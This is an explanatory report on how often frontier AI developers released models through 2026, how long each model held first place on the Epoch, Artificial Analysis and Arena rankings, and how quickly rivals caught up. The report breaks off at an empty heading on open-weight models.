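# How often frontier AI models are released and how long each stays in the lead

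## How often the main AI companies release new models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available when it is released. Almost all are large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to write prose and code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. A small group of companies builds them. The main American ones are OpenAI (whose models run ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (first Llama, now Muse Spark) and xAI (Grok). The main Chinese ones are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai (GLM).

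The main AI companies used to release a major model about once a year or less. OpenAI published GPT-2 in February 2019, GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each release one every month or two. Release cadence is the typical number of days between one developer's successive major releases. It is easy to calculate from a list of releases, but people compile that list in very different ways.

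### What counts as a release

A developer first trains a base model on a very large body of general text, which is usually the most expensive step. It then trains the model further to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. A newly named model can be a new base model, an old base model with more training, a smaller and cheaper variant, or a preview that customers can try before the final version is ready. Companies often do not disclose which of these a new release is.

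Gemini 2.5 Pro can be counted as one release or as five in twelve weeks. Google (2026), in its changelog for software developers, lists an experimental version on 25 March 2025, a paid preview on 4 April, revised previews on 6 May and 5 June, and a stable version on 17 June. Counting only stable versions would leave out Gemini 3 Pro, which had been the company's flagship, because Google shut it down in March 2026 while it was still a preview.

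A model's release date can also be unclear, because access may begin after the announcement or be suspended after launch. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026) but did not make it available to customers until 10 November (*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, suspended access on 12 June and began restoring it on 1 July (*Release notes*, 2026). A new name also doesn't always mean a separate model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are one underlying model, with stronger safeguards on the version open to everyone.

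Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, while customers can use a closed model only through its developer's service. Llama and most of the leading DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models are open-weight. GPT, Claude and Gemini are closed, although OpenAI and Google also publish smaller open-weight models. An open-weight model stays in circulation once people have copied it, but a developer can withdraw a closed model soon after release. Google stopped serving Gemini 3.7 Flash on 8 October 2026, 56 days after releasing it, and now redirects requests for it to its successor.

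### Four published counts

The best-known figures come from people who used quite different rules.

- Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counts flagship text and reasoning models from seven companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot), with models launched together counted once. The result is 8 releases in 2023 (starting with GPT-4 in March), 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in 2026 up to 16 July. The average gap across the whole group fell from 38 days to 29, 14 and then 8.
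- 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, relays an animated chart that spread on the social network X in September 2026. The chart covers "heavyweight" models from OpenAI and Anthropic alone, and shows one every 73 days in 2023 and one every 18 in 2026.
- Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated report built on a public tracker, lists 223 language models from ten developers between June 2018 and July 2026. It leaves out fine-tuned versions, research checkpoints and image, audio and video models. Its yearly totals are 21 in 2023, 55 in 2024, 84 in 2025 and 55 in the first seven months of 2026.
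- LMMarketCap's *AI Model Release Tracker* counts practically every variant. For the 180 days to early November 2026 it has 32 releases from OpenAI, 18 from Google and 16 from Anthropic.

The two-company figures can be checked by counting releases. One release every 73 days means five in a year: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1. For 2026, Anthropic's notes list nine launches up to 22 September, and OpenAI had six main ones. Those 15 releases in 265 days average one every 17.7 days.

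Segreto's series requires more caution. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a dated table of the models it has scored on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single capability score. The table runs to 13 August 2026 and includes small models and refreshed versions. Counting every date on which one of the same seven companies has an entry gives 11 for 2023, 26 for 2024, 41 for 2025 and 26 for 2026 up to 16 July.

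In all these series, releases became three to four times as frequent between 2023 and 2025, but the series differ for 2026. Annualized, Segreto's count of flagship models is up by nearly 80% on 2025, while the count from Epoch's table is up by about 18% and Keenable's by about 12%. Epoch may not yet have scored some recent models, so its 2026 figure could be a little low, but that would hardly explain the difference.

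Naming probably explains a good part of the increase in OpenAI's flagship releases. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August and November 2024 without changing its name, so a flagship count leaves those updates out. Its 2026 updates had new numbers (5.3, 5.4, 5.5), so the count includes them all. But naming can't explain the whole increase, because the newer updates were also bigger. The two GPT-4o updates together added about half a point on the ECI, while the step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 added more than two.

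Segreto also points out that industry totals rise whenever another company starts releasing models. The time between a single company's releases is a better guide. Segreto puts Anthropic's average gap at 116 days in 2024, 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's at 103, 52 and 35. Segreto calls this a clean halving each year, which fits Anthropic well, but OpenAI's average fell by only about a third from 2025 to 2026.

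### Each developer's record

The table below lists the main launches and leaves out most cheaper models, such as Anthropic's Haiku and OpenAI's "mini" versions. It includes Google's mid-priced Flash models for 2026 because Google released little else for much of that year. Anthropic's dates since August 2025 and nearly all of Google's come from the companies. Most of the others come from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's dates match Anthropic's notes for all eleven launches that appear in both, but its date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is six days later than Google's, and it lacks some models, including xAI's Grok 4.1.

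| Developer | Main releases to the end of 2025 | Releases in 2026 | Days between 2026 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-2 (Feb 2019), GPT-3 (May 2020), GPT-4 (14 Mar 2023), GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023), GPT-4o (13 May 2024), o1-preview (12 Sep 2024), o1 (17 Dec 2024), GPT-4.5 (27 Feb 2025), o3 (16 Apr 2025), GPT-5 (7 Aug 2025), GPT-5.1 (13 Nov 2025), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec 2025) | GPT-5.3 Codex (5 Feb), GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr), GPT-5.6 (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22 Sep), GPT-6.2 (Nov) | 28, 49, 77, 56, 19 (to 22 Sep) |
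| Anthropic | Claude 1 (14 Mar 2023), Claude 2 (11 Jul 2023), Claude 2.1 (21 Nov 2023), Claude 3 Opus (29 Feb 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 Jun 2024, upgraded 22 Oct), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb 2025), Opus 4 (22 May 2025), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug 2025), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep 2025), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov 2025) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun), Opus 5 (24 Jul), Fable 5.1 (1 Sep), Opus 5.5 (22 Sep), Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | 70, 42, 12, 45, 39, 21, 48 |
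| Google | PaLM 2 (17 May 2023), Gemini 1.0 Pro (13 Dec 2023), 1.5 Pro (9 Apr 2024), 2.0 Flash (11 Dec 2024), 2.0 Pro (5 Feb 2025), 2.5 Pro (25 Mar 2025), 3 Pro (18 Nov 2025), 3 Flash (17 Dec 2025) | 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), 3.5 Flash (19 May), 3.6 Flash (21 Jul), 3.7 Flash (13 Aug), 3.8 Flash (2 Sep), Gemini 4 Argon (13 Oct), 4 Carbon (10 Nov), 4 Neon (18 Nov) | 89, 63, 23, 20, 41, 28, 8 |
| Meta | LLaMA (24 Feb 2023), Llama 2 (18 Jul 2023), Llama 3 (18 Apr 2024), Llama 3.1 (23 Jul 2024), Llama 3.3 (6 Dec 2024), Llama 4 (5 Apr 2025) | Muse Spark (8 Apr), 1.1 (9 Jul), 1.2 (5 Aug), 1.3 (2 Sep) | 92, 27, 28 |
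| xAI | Grok 3 (9 Apr 2025), Grok 4 (9 Jul 2025), Grok 4 Fast (19 Sep 2025) | Grok 4.20 (17 Feb), 4.3 Beta (17 Apr), 4.5 (8 Jul), 4.6 (12 Aug), 4.7 (about 21 Sep) | 59, 82, 35, about 40 |
| DeepSeek | V2 (7 May 2024), V3 (26 Dec 2024), R1 (20 Jan 2025), V3.2 (1 Dec 2025) | V4-Pro (24 Apr), V4 Flash update (31 Jul), V4 Pro update (13 Aug) | 98, 13 |
| Alibaba | Qwen-14B (24 Sep 2023), Qwen2 (7 Jun 2024), Qwen2.5 (19 Sep 2024), Qwen3 (28 Apr 2025), Qwen3-Max (24 Sep 2025) | Qwen 3.5 Plus (16 Feb), 3.6 Plus (31 Mar), 3.7-Max (19 May), 3.8 Max (2 Aug) | 43, 49, 75 |
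| Moonshot | Kimi K2 (12 Jul 2025), K2 Thinking (6 Nov 2025) | K2.5 (27 Jan), K2.6 (20 Apr), K2.7 Code (12 Jun), K3 (16 Jul) | 83, 53, 34 |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.6 (30 Sep 2025), GLM-4.7 (22 Dec 2025) | GLM-5 (11 Feb), 5.1 (7 Apr), 5.2 (16 Jun) | 55, 70 |

**OpenAI.** The median gap between the launches in the table fell from about 73 days in 2025 to 49 in 2026. The gaps between whole-number versions shortened later and less steadily. GPT-4 came more than 33 months after GPT-3 (Segreto gives 29), GPT-5 nearly 29 months after GPT-4, and GPT-6 Astra about 13 months after GPT-5. During much of the wait for GPT-5, OpenAI released its o-series of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI published *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* in November 2026. It also now retires old versions quickly. 新智元 reported that GPT-5.5, released in April, was due to leave ChatGPT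 on 14 October.

**Anthropic's** median gap between releases fell from about 66 days to 42, mostly because its range of products widened. In 2026 a new Opus has appeared every six to ten weeks, with no clear trend since the spring. In June the company added the more capable Fable line, with gaps of 84 and then 69 days between releases. Including Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic made twelve launches between 1 January and 9 November, about one every 26 days.

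**Google.** Google has released its smaller models faster than its largest ones. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026, but it was still "coming soon" in early September. Shao cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google discarded internal candidates because they did not improve enough on Flash. The changelog lists no 3.5 Pro up to 13 October, when Google released Gemini 4 Argon, 236 days after Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google released three more Gemini 4 models in November: Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen (EconoTimes, *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update*, 2026). *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents Neon as a cheaper model for coding and analysis.

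Meta released no frontier model for a year and three days after Llama 4, then moved to monthly updates by the summer of 2026. Writing in July, Segreto wrongly described Meta as silent since Llama 4. xAI shortened the gaps between its releases from two to three months to five or six weeks.

Of all the companies in the table, the Chinese developer Moonshot has sped up most clearly, from 117 days between its two 2025 models to 34 days before Kimi K3. Zhipu has kept releasing a model every seven to twelve weeks. The gaps between Alibaba's numbered versions grew during 2026, though it released other Qwen models in between. DeepSeek waited almost five months before releasing V4-Pro, then updated the V4 series twice within two weeks. The dates for all four Chinese developers stop in mid-August, and LMMarketCap lists later DeepSeek and GLM models.

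### Are only Anthropic and OpenAI speeding up?

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, suggested on 19 June 2026 that if AI can help to improve AI, even in a limited way, companies where this is happening should keep speeding up their releases. He thought this appeared to be true only of Anthropic and OpenAI.

A day later, SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested the claim. It counted flagship models and major version changes from five companies since the start of 2023: 13 from Anthropic, 11 from OpenAI, 8 from Google, 7 from Meta and 5 from DeepSeek. In the latest four quarters, Anthropic released 6, OpenAI 5, Google 4, DeepSeek 2 and Meta none. Anthropic's rate had roughly tripled and OpenAI's had more than doubled. Google's had been flat until a burst of releases in the spring of 2026, and DeepSeek's was steady. SwiftAlerts concluded that Mollick's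 pattern was real, but warned that more money, better management or a decision to ship more often could also produce it.

The test had weaknesses even then. SwiftAlerts set out to exclude point releases but counted Claude models up to Opus 4.8. It overlooked Muse Spark, which Meta had released in April, so its count of zero for Meta was wrong. It also left out xAI and every Chinese developer except DeepSeek, including Moonshot, whose releases were already getting closer together.

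Later releases do not support the "only" in Mollick's claim. Between 1 January to 19 June and 20 June to the end of November, two periods of nearly equal length, the number of launches in the table rose from two to six for Google, one to three for Meta, two to three for xAI and three to four for OpenAI. Anthropic had four in each period, or five and then seven if Sonnet and Haiku are included. Most of Google's extra releases were Flash models, and its top tier did not advance until October, which supports Mollick's claim about Google in the summer but not about Meta.

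### Why releases have become more frequent

The most directly supported explanation is that companies now release more updates per base model. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, quotes Noah Faro of the AI finance start-up Farsight on the first week of September, when Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models within three days. Faro described most of them as point updates to existing models, with GPT-6 Astra as the exception. Some updates add little. GPT-5.1, for example, scored slightly below GPT-5 on the ECI. Segreto adds that a company can stop saving improvements for a yearly flagship only once. Any further acceleration has to come from somewhere else, which is a good reason to distrust forecasts of a new frontier model every day by 2029, or by early 2027 as Stability AI's founder Emad Mostaque has suggested.

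AI companies compete for customers, but it is harder to establish how much this affects how often they release models. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from the web-hosting company Vercel that give AI models a half-life of six weeks, with most AI traffic going to models less than two months old. A company that pauses for half a year therefore risks losing business. But customers can switch this fast only because companies keep releasing new models, so the short half-life is partly a result of frequent releases. Google's statement about its own plans is better evidence. *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* (Lundy) reports that the company said in July it would release models and updates almost monthly, which Lundy reads as a response to OpenAI and Anthropic.

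Rivalry also shows in the timing of releases. Anthropic and OpenAI released models on the same day on 5 February and again on 22 September. Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at the University of Notre Dame, told CNBC that the September cluster was no coincidence, and that developers were competing for customers' budgets while Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that everyone was speeding up, but attributed that week's rush partly to people returning from their summer holidays. Clusters like these show that companies consider each other's plans when choosing release dates, but not that they build more models as a result. The evidence that investor pressure speeds up releases is weaker still. 钛媒体's *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”*, a Chinese commentary published after Anthropic's stock-market listing, argues that releases have become a performance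 target, but this is an opinion about motives.

The third explanation is that AI now does part of the development work. The companies' own figures strongly suggest that it does. According to 新智元, Anthropic reported that Claude could independently lead less than 1% of the company's AI research and development work in February 2026, 12% in May, 22% in July and 26% in August. By mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI were putting in 3.1 times as many working days as the human researchers, counting eight hours as a day. Describing Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google said that long-running loops of AI agents "recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models".

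It is unclear whether this work shortened the gaps between releases. Anthropic's average gap had already halved during 2025, when engineers were using AI to write code but Claude could not yet lead even 1% of the work. The link is more plausible in the second half of 2026, when, according to 新智元, Anthropic's average gap fell from 46 days to 26 while Claude's share of the work rose. But Anthropic also added a second top-end product line in those months, which would have shortened the average anyway.

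Google's releases this year suggest that computing power still limits the pace of new models. Shao reports that Flash models take less computing power to modify than the larger Pro models, so several teams can try out changes to them in parallel. In July Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to between $195 billion and $205 billion, much of it for data centres and chips. More hardware could shorten the gaps between releases whether or not AI is doing the research, so release dates alone cannot show which of the two is responsible.

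## How long a model keeps first place

A record model scores higher at release than every earlier model on a given scoreboard. Its lead is the number of days until the next record model. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-4 led for almost a year from March 2023, and later leads have had a median of about seven weeks. Most of the drop happened at once, when GPT-4 lost first place in early 2024. Leads have changed much less since then, although the main companies now release models several times as often.

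### How the scoreboards work

Epoch AI runs some of the ECI's benchmarks itself and takes other scores from developers and benchmark creators. Few models have scores on every benchmark, so Epoch can't just average the results. It assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch then chooses the values of C, D and s that best fit all the results. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch recalculates the fit when it adds models or benchmarks, so old scores can shift slightly.

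The current version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index averages scores from nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Artificial Analysis, the firm behind it, runs every model under the same conditions. The firm replaces tests as models master them, and it published nine versions of the index between January and November 2026, counting minor revisions. Scores from different versions are not comparable. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 64.9 in June and 50 in September, mainly because the tests had become harder. In October the firm added a separate Progress Index, which puts models from different periods on one continuous scale.

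Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, ranks models using votes from visitors, who type a request and choose the better of two unnamed models' answers. It turns the votes into ratings with a Bradley–Terry model, which uses the difference between two models' ratings to predict how often one beats the other. A model rated 100 points higher is expected to win about 64% of votes, and one rated 10 points higher about 51%. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, some votes now come from ordinary chats that the site turns into comparisons midway. In those votes, the answer on the left had an advantage, as did models from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies. Arena adjusts the ratings for both effects.

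### Leads on the Epoch index

The table below lists every lead since GPT-4, calculated from Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026. It starts with GPT-4 because the public index has no scores for models from before 2023. The table uses Google's release date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using Epoch's later date would extend o1's lead to 104 days and shorten Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 16.

| Model | Took first place | Days in first place | Points above previous leader |
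|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 352 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 40 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April version) | 9 Apr 2024 | 34 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 38 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 84 | 1.2 |
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 96 | 6.6 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 98 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | 22 | 2.0 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 55 | 2.4 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 58 | 0.5 |
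| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 61 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 42 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 23 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 56 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 28 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 49 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 47 | 3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | at least 84 | 0.8 |

Grouped by the year in which each model took first place, leads averaged 65 days in 2024, 45 in 2025 and at least 52 in 2026. The 2026 average is a minimum because it includes Claude Fable 5, which was still first after 84 days. The three completed leads in 2026 averaged 41 days. Lead lengths varied a lot in 2024. Three leads in a row that spring lasted 34 to 40 days, shorter than five of the seven that began in 2025.

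Epoch counts a change of leader whenever a model's estimated score exceeds the previous best, even by a small margin. It says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. Four of the 17 changes since GPT-4 had margins of less than one point. If a new model had to beat the leader by at least one point, o3 would have led for 113 days and GPT-5 for 103, and GPT-5.5 Pro would still have led on 1 September, after 131 days. The yearly averages would then be 70 days for 2024, 63 for 2025 and at least 69 for 2026, which is almost no decline. The one-point threshold is arbitrary, but it is smaller than the uncertainty in most of these scores.

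A revision of this size did change how long GPT-5.5 Pro held the lead. In mid-2026, Epoch scored GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.29 and Claude Fable 5 at 161.00, and named GPT-5.5 Pro the current leader. By September, a new fit had put Fable 5 ahead, at 162.48 to 161.71. This moved the end of GPT-5.5 Pro's lead back to 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5.

GPT-4's lead is a single case, and it would have ended after about eight months if GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, had scored slightly higher. GPT-4 Turbo is only 0.2 points below GPT-4. Even eight months would be more than twice as long as any completed lead since, so the sharp drop after GPT-4 is much better supported than the small decline that followed.

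### Companies lead for longer than their models

OpenAI often replaced its own model at the top. Its models held first place on the ECI for 216 days from April 2025 and for another 180 days from December 2025, with four OpenAI models leading in each period. Gemini 3 Pro led for the 23 days in between. From the release of o1-mini in September 2024 to that of Fable 5 in June 2026, OpenAI led for 590 of 635 days, and two Google models led for the other 45.

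When a company releases improved models more often, each model's lead gets shorter without the company losing ground to its rivals. In eight of the 17 changes at the top since GPT-4, one OpenAI model replaced another. In the other nine, one company overtook another, but these changes do not show overtaking happening faster over time. OpenAI's unbroken periods in first place in 2025 and 2026 were much longer than its 72 days there in the spring of 2024. Short leads for individual models are therefore weak evidence that competition at the top has become closer.

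### First place on the Artificial Analysis index in 2026

Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic first for much of 2026, including months when OpenAI led on the ECI. At the start of the year, GPT-5.2 was one point ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*). Anthropic moved ahead in February (The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). For early June, the table relies on a ranking copied by another site (MEO Advisors, *AA Intelligence Index*, 2026) and on The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. The later rows come from Artificial Analysis itself.

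| Date in 2026 | First place | Second place | Index version |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | GPT-5.2 (50) | Claude Opus 4.5 (49) | 4.0 |
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 4.0 |
| 7 June | Claude Opus 4.8 (61.4) | GPT-5.5 (60.2) | 4.0 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 (64.9) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.0 |
| 17 July | Claude Fable 5 (60) | GPT-5.6 Sol (59) | 4.1 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (61) | Claude Fable 5 (60) | 4.1 |
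| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 (66) | Claude Opus 5 (63) | 4.1.1 |
| 9 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (53 each) | – | 4.3 |
| 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | GPT-6 Astra (57) | 5.0 |
| 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | GPT-6.2 Astra (about 62) | 5 |

Fable 5 led this index for 45 days and Opus 5 for 39. On the ECI, Opus 5 never passed Fable 5. The two models are only about one point apart on each index, and Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) describes them as "effectively tied".

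In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six companies with a model above 50 points, up from two in early June. They were Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, xAI (by then called SpaceXAI), Zhipu and Meta. The top three models came from different companies and were within three points of each other. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found, mainly from 2025 results, that the gap between the top models was shrinking.

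By October, Anthropic and OpenAI were well ahead again. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 of its index, their models took all of the top five places, and Google, the next company, was eight points behind first place. Both leading companies had released stronger models since July, but Artificial Analysis had also replaced much of the index with harder tests. When several models get nearly everything right on an easy test, their scores are close together even if their abilities differ. A count of companies above 50 points therefore can't show on its own how close the competition is.

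Changing the tests can also change which model is first. On 4 September, the day after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2 of its index, with Fable 5.1 first and Astra second. Five days later, the two were tied at 53 under version 4.3, although no company had released a new model in between. Artificial Analysis had replaced two tests that together made up 15% of the score. Astra scored 59% on the new set of command-line tasks, and Fable 5.1 scored 52%. Artificial Analysis had good reasons for the changes, since models had nearly mastered some older tests and private questions make it harder for developers to train for the index.

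The choice of release date can determine whether a model ever held first place. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60, one point above Opus 5.5. Counting from Google's announcement, it led for 12 days, until Anthropic released Fable 5.2. But customers could not use Carbon until the day after Fable 5.2 came out, so counting from the day it became available, it never led.

Fable 5.2 still led on 17 November, when Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra second. The winner again depended on the choice of tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology.

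### First place on Arena

Models that take first place on Arena keep it for an average of 35 days, according to a short article by Peter Smith on the website Aigazine. Smith attributes the figure to Arena's analysis of every leading model since mid-2023, and adds that most former leaders drop out of the top five within five months and out of the top ten in about seven. The article doesn't list the models or dates, so the figure is hard to check. If the average covers mid-2023 to early 2026, it implies about 26 leaders, nearly twice as many as on the ECI. This is plausible, because Arena often lists updated versions of a model separately.

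Arena's listing dates add further uncertainty because they can differ from release dates by two or three weeks, which is large compared with the average lead of five weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, but Arena did not add it to the main text ranking until 31 July. Arena listed Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, 13 days before the release date in Google's changelog.

Gemini 2.5 Pro led Arena for more than six months, according to Google's November 2025 announcement of Gemini 3, but it led Epoch's benchmark-based ECI for 22 days. This is partly because Google updated 2.5 Pro twice under the same name. Arena also ranks models by people's votes, and people may prefer an answer because it is clear or pleasant to read, even when another model would do better on a difficult exam.

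*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) argued that Arena's practices favoured large companies. Developers could test several unreleased variants in private and publish only the best result, and Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, chance alone would put the best score about two standard errors above the true one. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Developers can use this data to train models to give answers that Arena's voters like.

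Arena replied that any developer could submit more models for testing, and that companies that tested fewer were not treated unfairly. This is only a partial answer because a small developer may not be able to afford to test dozens of variants. Votes cast after a model's release should gradually correct an initial score that was too high by luck. But a new model that takes first place usually does so within weeks, before new votes have had much time to correct its score.

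### A leader that customers could not use

Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5 first on its index without a break from 9 June 2026, even though Anthropic suspended access to the model for 19 days. During the suspension, the highest-scoring model available to customers was Opus 4.8 on this index and GPT-5.5 Pro on the ECI. Arena was stricter in four categories, including coding, where in July it recalculated Fable 5's scores using only votes from 1 July onwards, when access began to return.

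Fable 5's score also included some answers from another model, Opus 4.8, which responded when Fable 5's safeguards blocked a question. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened on 9% of the questions in its test of factual knowledge. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when testers included these answers, but much lower when they treated refusals as failures. Including Opus 4.8's answers is reasonable for a customer who receives the combined service, but it makes the score a less exact measure of Fable 5 itself.

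### Do users move to each new leader?

Customers adopt new models quickly, but not necessarily the one in first place. The Vercel figures above show traffic moving to recent models, but not whether those models led any scoreboard. Price gives many customers a reason to choose something else. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the current leader costs $26.54 and takes about 44 minutes per task on the index. GPT-6.2 Sol matches the score of GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place in September, at about 15% of the cost. Kan and colleagues argue that many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2, so the leader can change without those customers switching models.

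## How long rivals and open-weight models take to catch up

Anthropic was the first rival to match GPT-4, and it took almost a year. Google later matched OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5 in a little over three months each, while a typical rival took about eight months. This lag fell sharply after GPT-4 but has not clearly fallen since. Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models about two to ten months behind, depending mainly on which tests are used.

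### Measuring the gap

A catch-up lag is the number of days between the first model reaching a given score and a rival's model reaching it. It is called the horizontal gap because it is the sideways distance between two lines on a chart of scores over time. The vertical gap is the difference in points between two developers' best models on one date.

In Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026, for example, Google's best model was Gemini 3.7 Flash. It scored 5.4 points below Claude Fable 5 (the vertical gap) and came out 161 days after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, the first model to reach Gemini 3.7 Flash's score (the horizontal gap).

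The lag in days also depends on how fast the leading models are improving. Epoch AI estimates that record scores on the ECI rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and by 14 points a year among reasoning models. A company that stays 7 points behind the leader is 14 months behind at the slower rate but 6 months behind at the faster one. Its lag in time can therefore shrink even though its models are no closer to the leader's in ability.

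### Matching GPT-4, o1 and GPT-5

The table below shows how many days each developer took to match each of three OpenAI models, and which model did it. A match means a score at least as high, based on Epoch AI's September scores. "Up to" marks developers that may have caught up sooner, because Epoch has not scored their earlier flagship models.

| Developer | GPT-4 (14 Mar 2023) | o1 (17 Dec 2024) | GPT-5 (7 Aug 2025) |
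|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 427 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 98 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 103 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Anthropic | 352 (Claude 3 Opus) | 156 (Opus 4) | 182 (Opus 4.6) |
| xAI | up to 639 (Grok-2) | 204 (Grok 4) | 194 (Grok 4.20) |
| Alibaba | 555 (Qwen2.5) | 220 (Qwen3, July 2025 version) | 285 (Qwen3.7-Max) |
| DeepSeek | 653 (V3) | 286 (V3.2-Exp) | 358 (V4 Flash update) |
| Moonshot | up to 851 (Kimi K2) | 324 (K2 Thinking) | 256 (K2.6) |
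| Zhipu | up to 931 (GLM-4.6) | 370 (GLM-4.7) | 243 (GLM-5.1) |
| Meta | 497 (Llama 3.1) | 477 (Muse Spark) | 244 (Muse Spark) |

Excluding the three developers marked "up to", the median lag fell from 497 days for GPT-4 to 220 for o1, then rose slightly to 244 for GPT-5. With all eight developers included, the median was 253 days for o1 and 244 for GPT-5. Four of the eight took longer to match GPT-5 than o1, and the other four took less time. The time record models spent in first place followed much the same pattern.

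Muse Spark passed the levels of o1 and GPT-5 on the same day, so Meta's drop from 477 days to 244 is the time between those two models' releases. It is not evidence that Meta sped up.

Tiny differences in score can add months to a lag. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 109 days after GPT-5 and scored 149.97, compared with GPT-5's 150. Epoch's 90% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 148.0 to 152.7, so the two models are effectively tied. But if catching up requires a score of at least 150, Anthropic didn't catch up until Opus 4.6, which adds more than ten weeks to its lag.

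If any score within one point counted as a match, Anthropic's lag in matching GPT-5 would fall to 109 days and DeepSeek's to 260. Some of the lags for o1, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly matched after 69 days, would also shorten. The median lag across all eight developers would then be 212 days for o1 and 240 for GPT-5, so near misses don't explain why the lags have stopped shrinking.

Revisions to the index can matter even more. In the scores that Epoch AI published in May, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched GPT-5.2 Pro 70 days after OpenAI released it in December 2025. The September scores put Gemini 3.1 Pro half a point too low to match, so Google's first match became Gemini 3.7 Flash, after 245 days. A single company's lag at a single level is therefore much less reliable than the pattern across all companies and levels.

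### The best open-weight models

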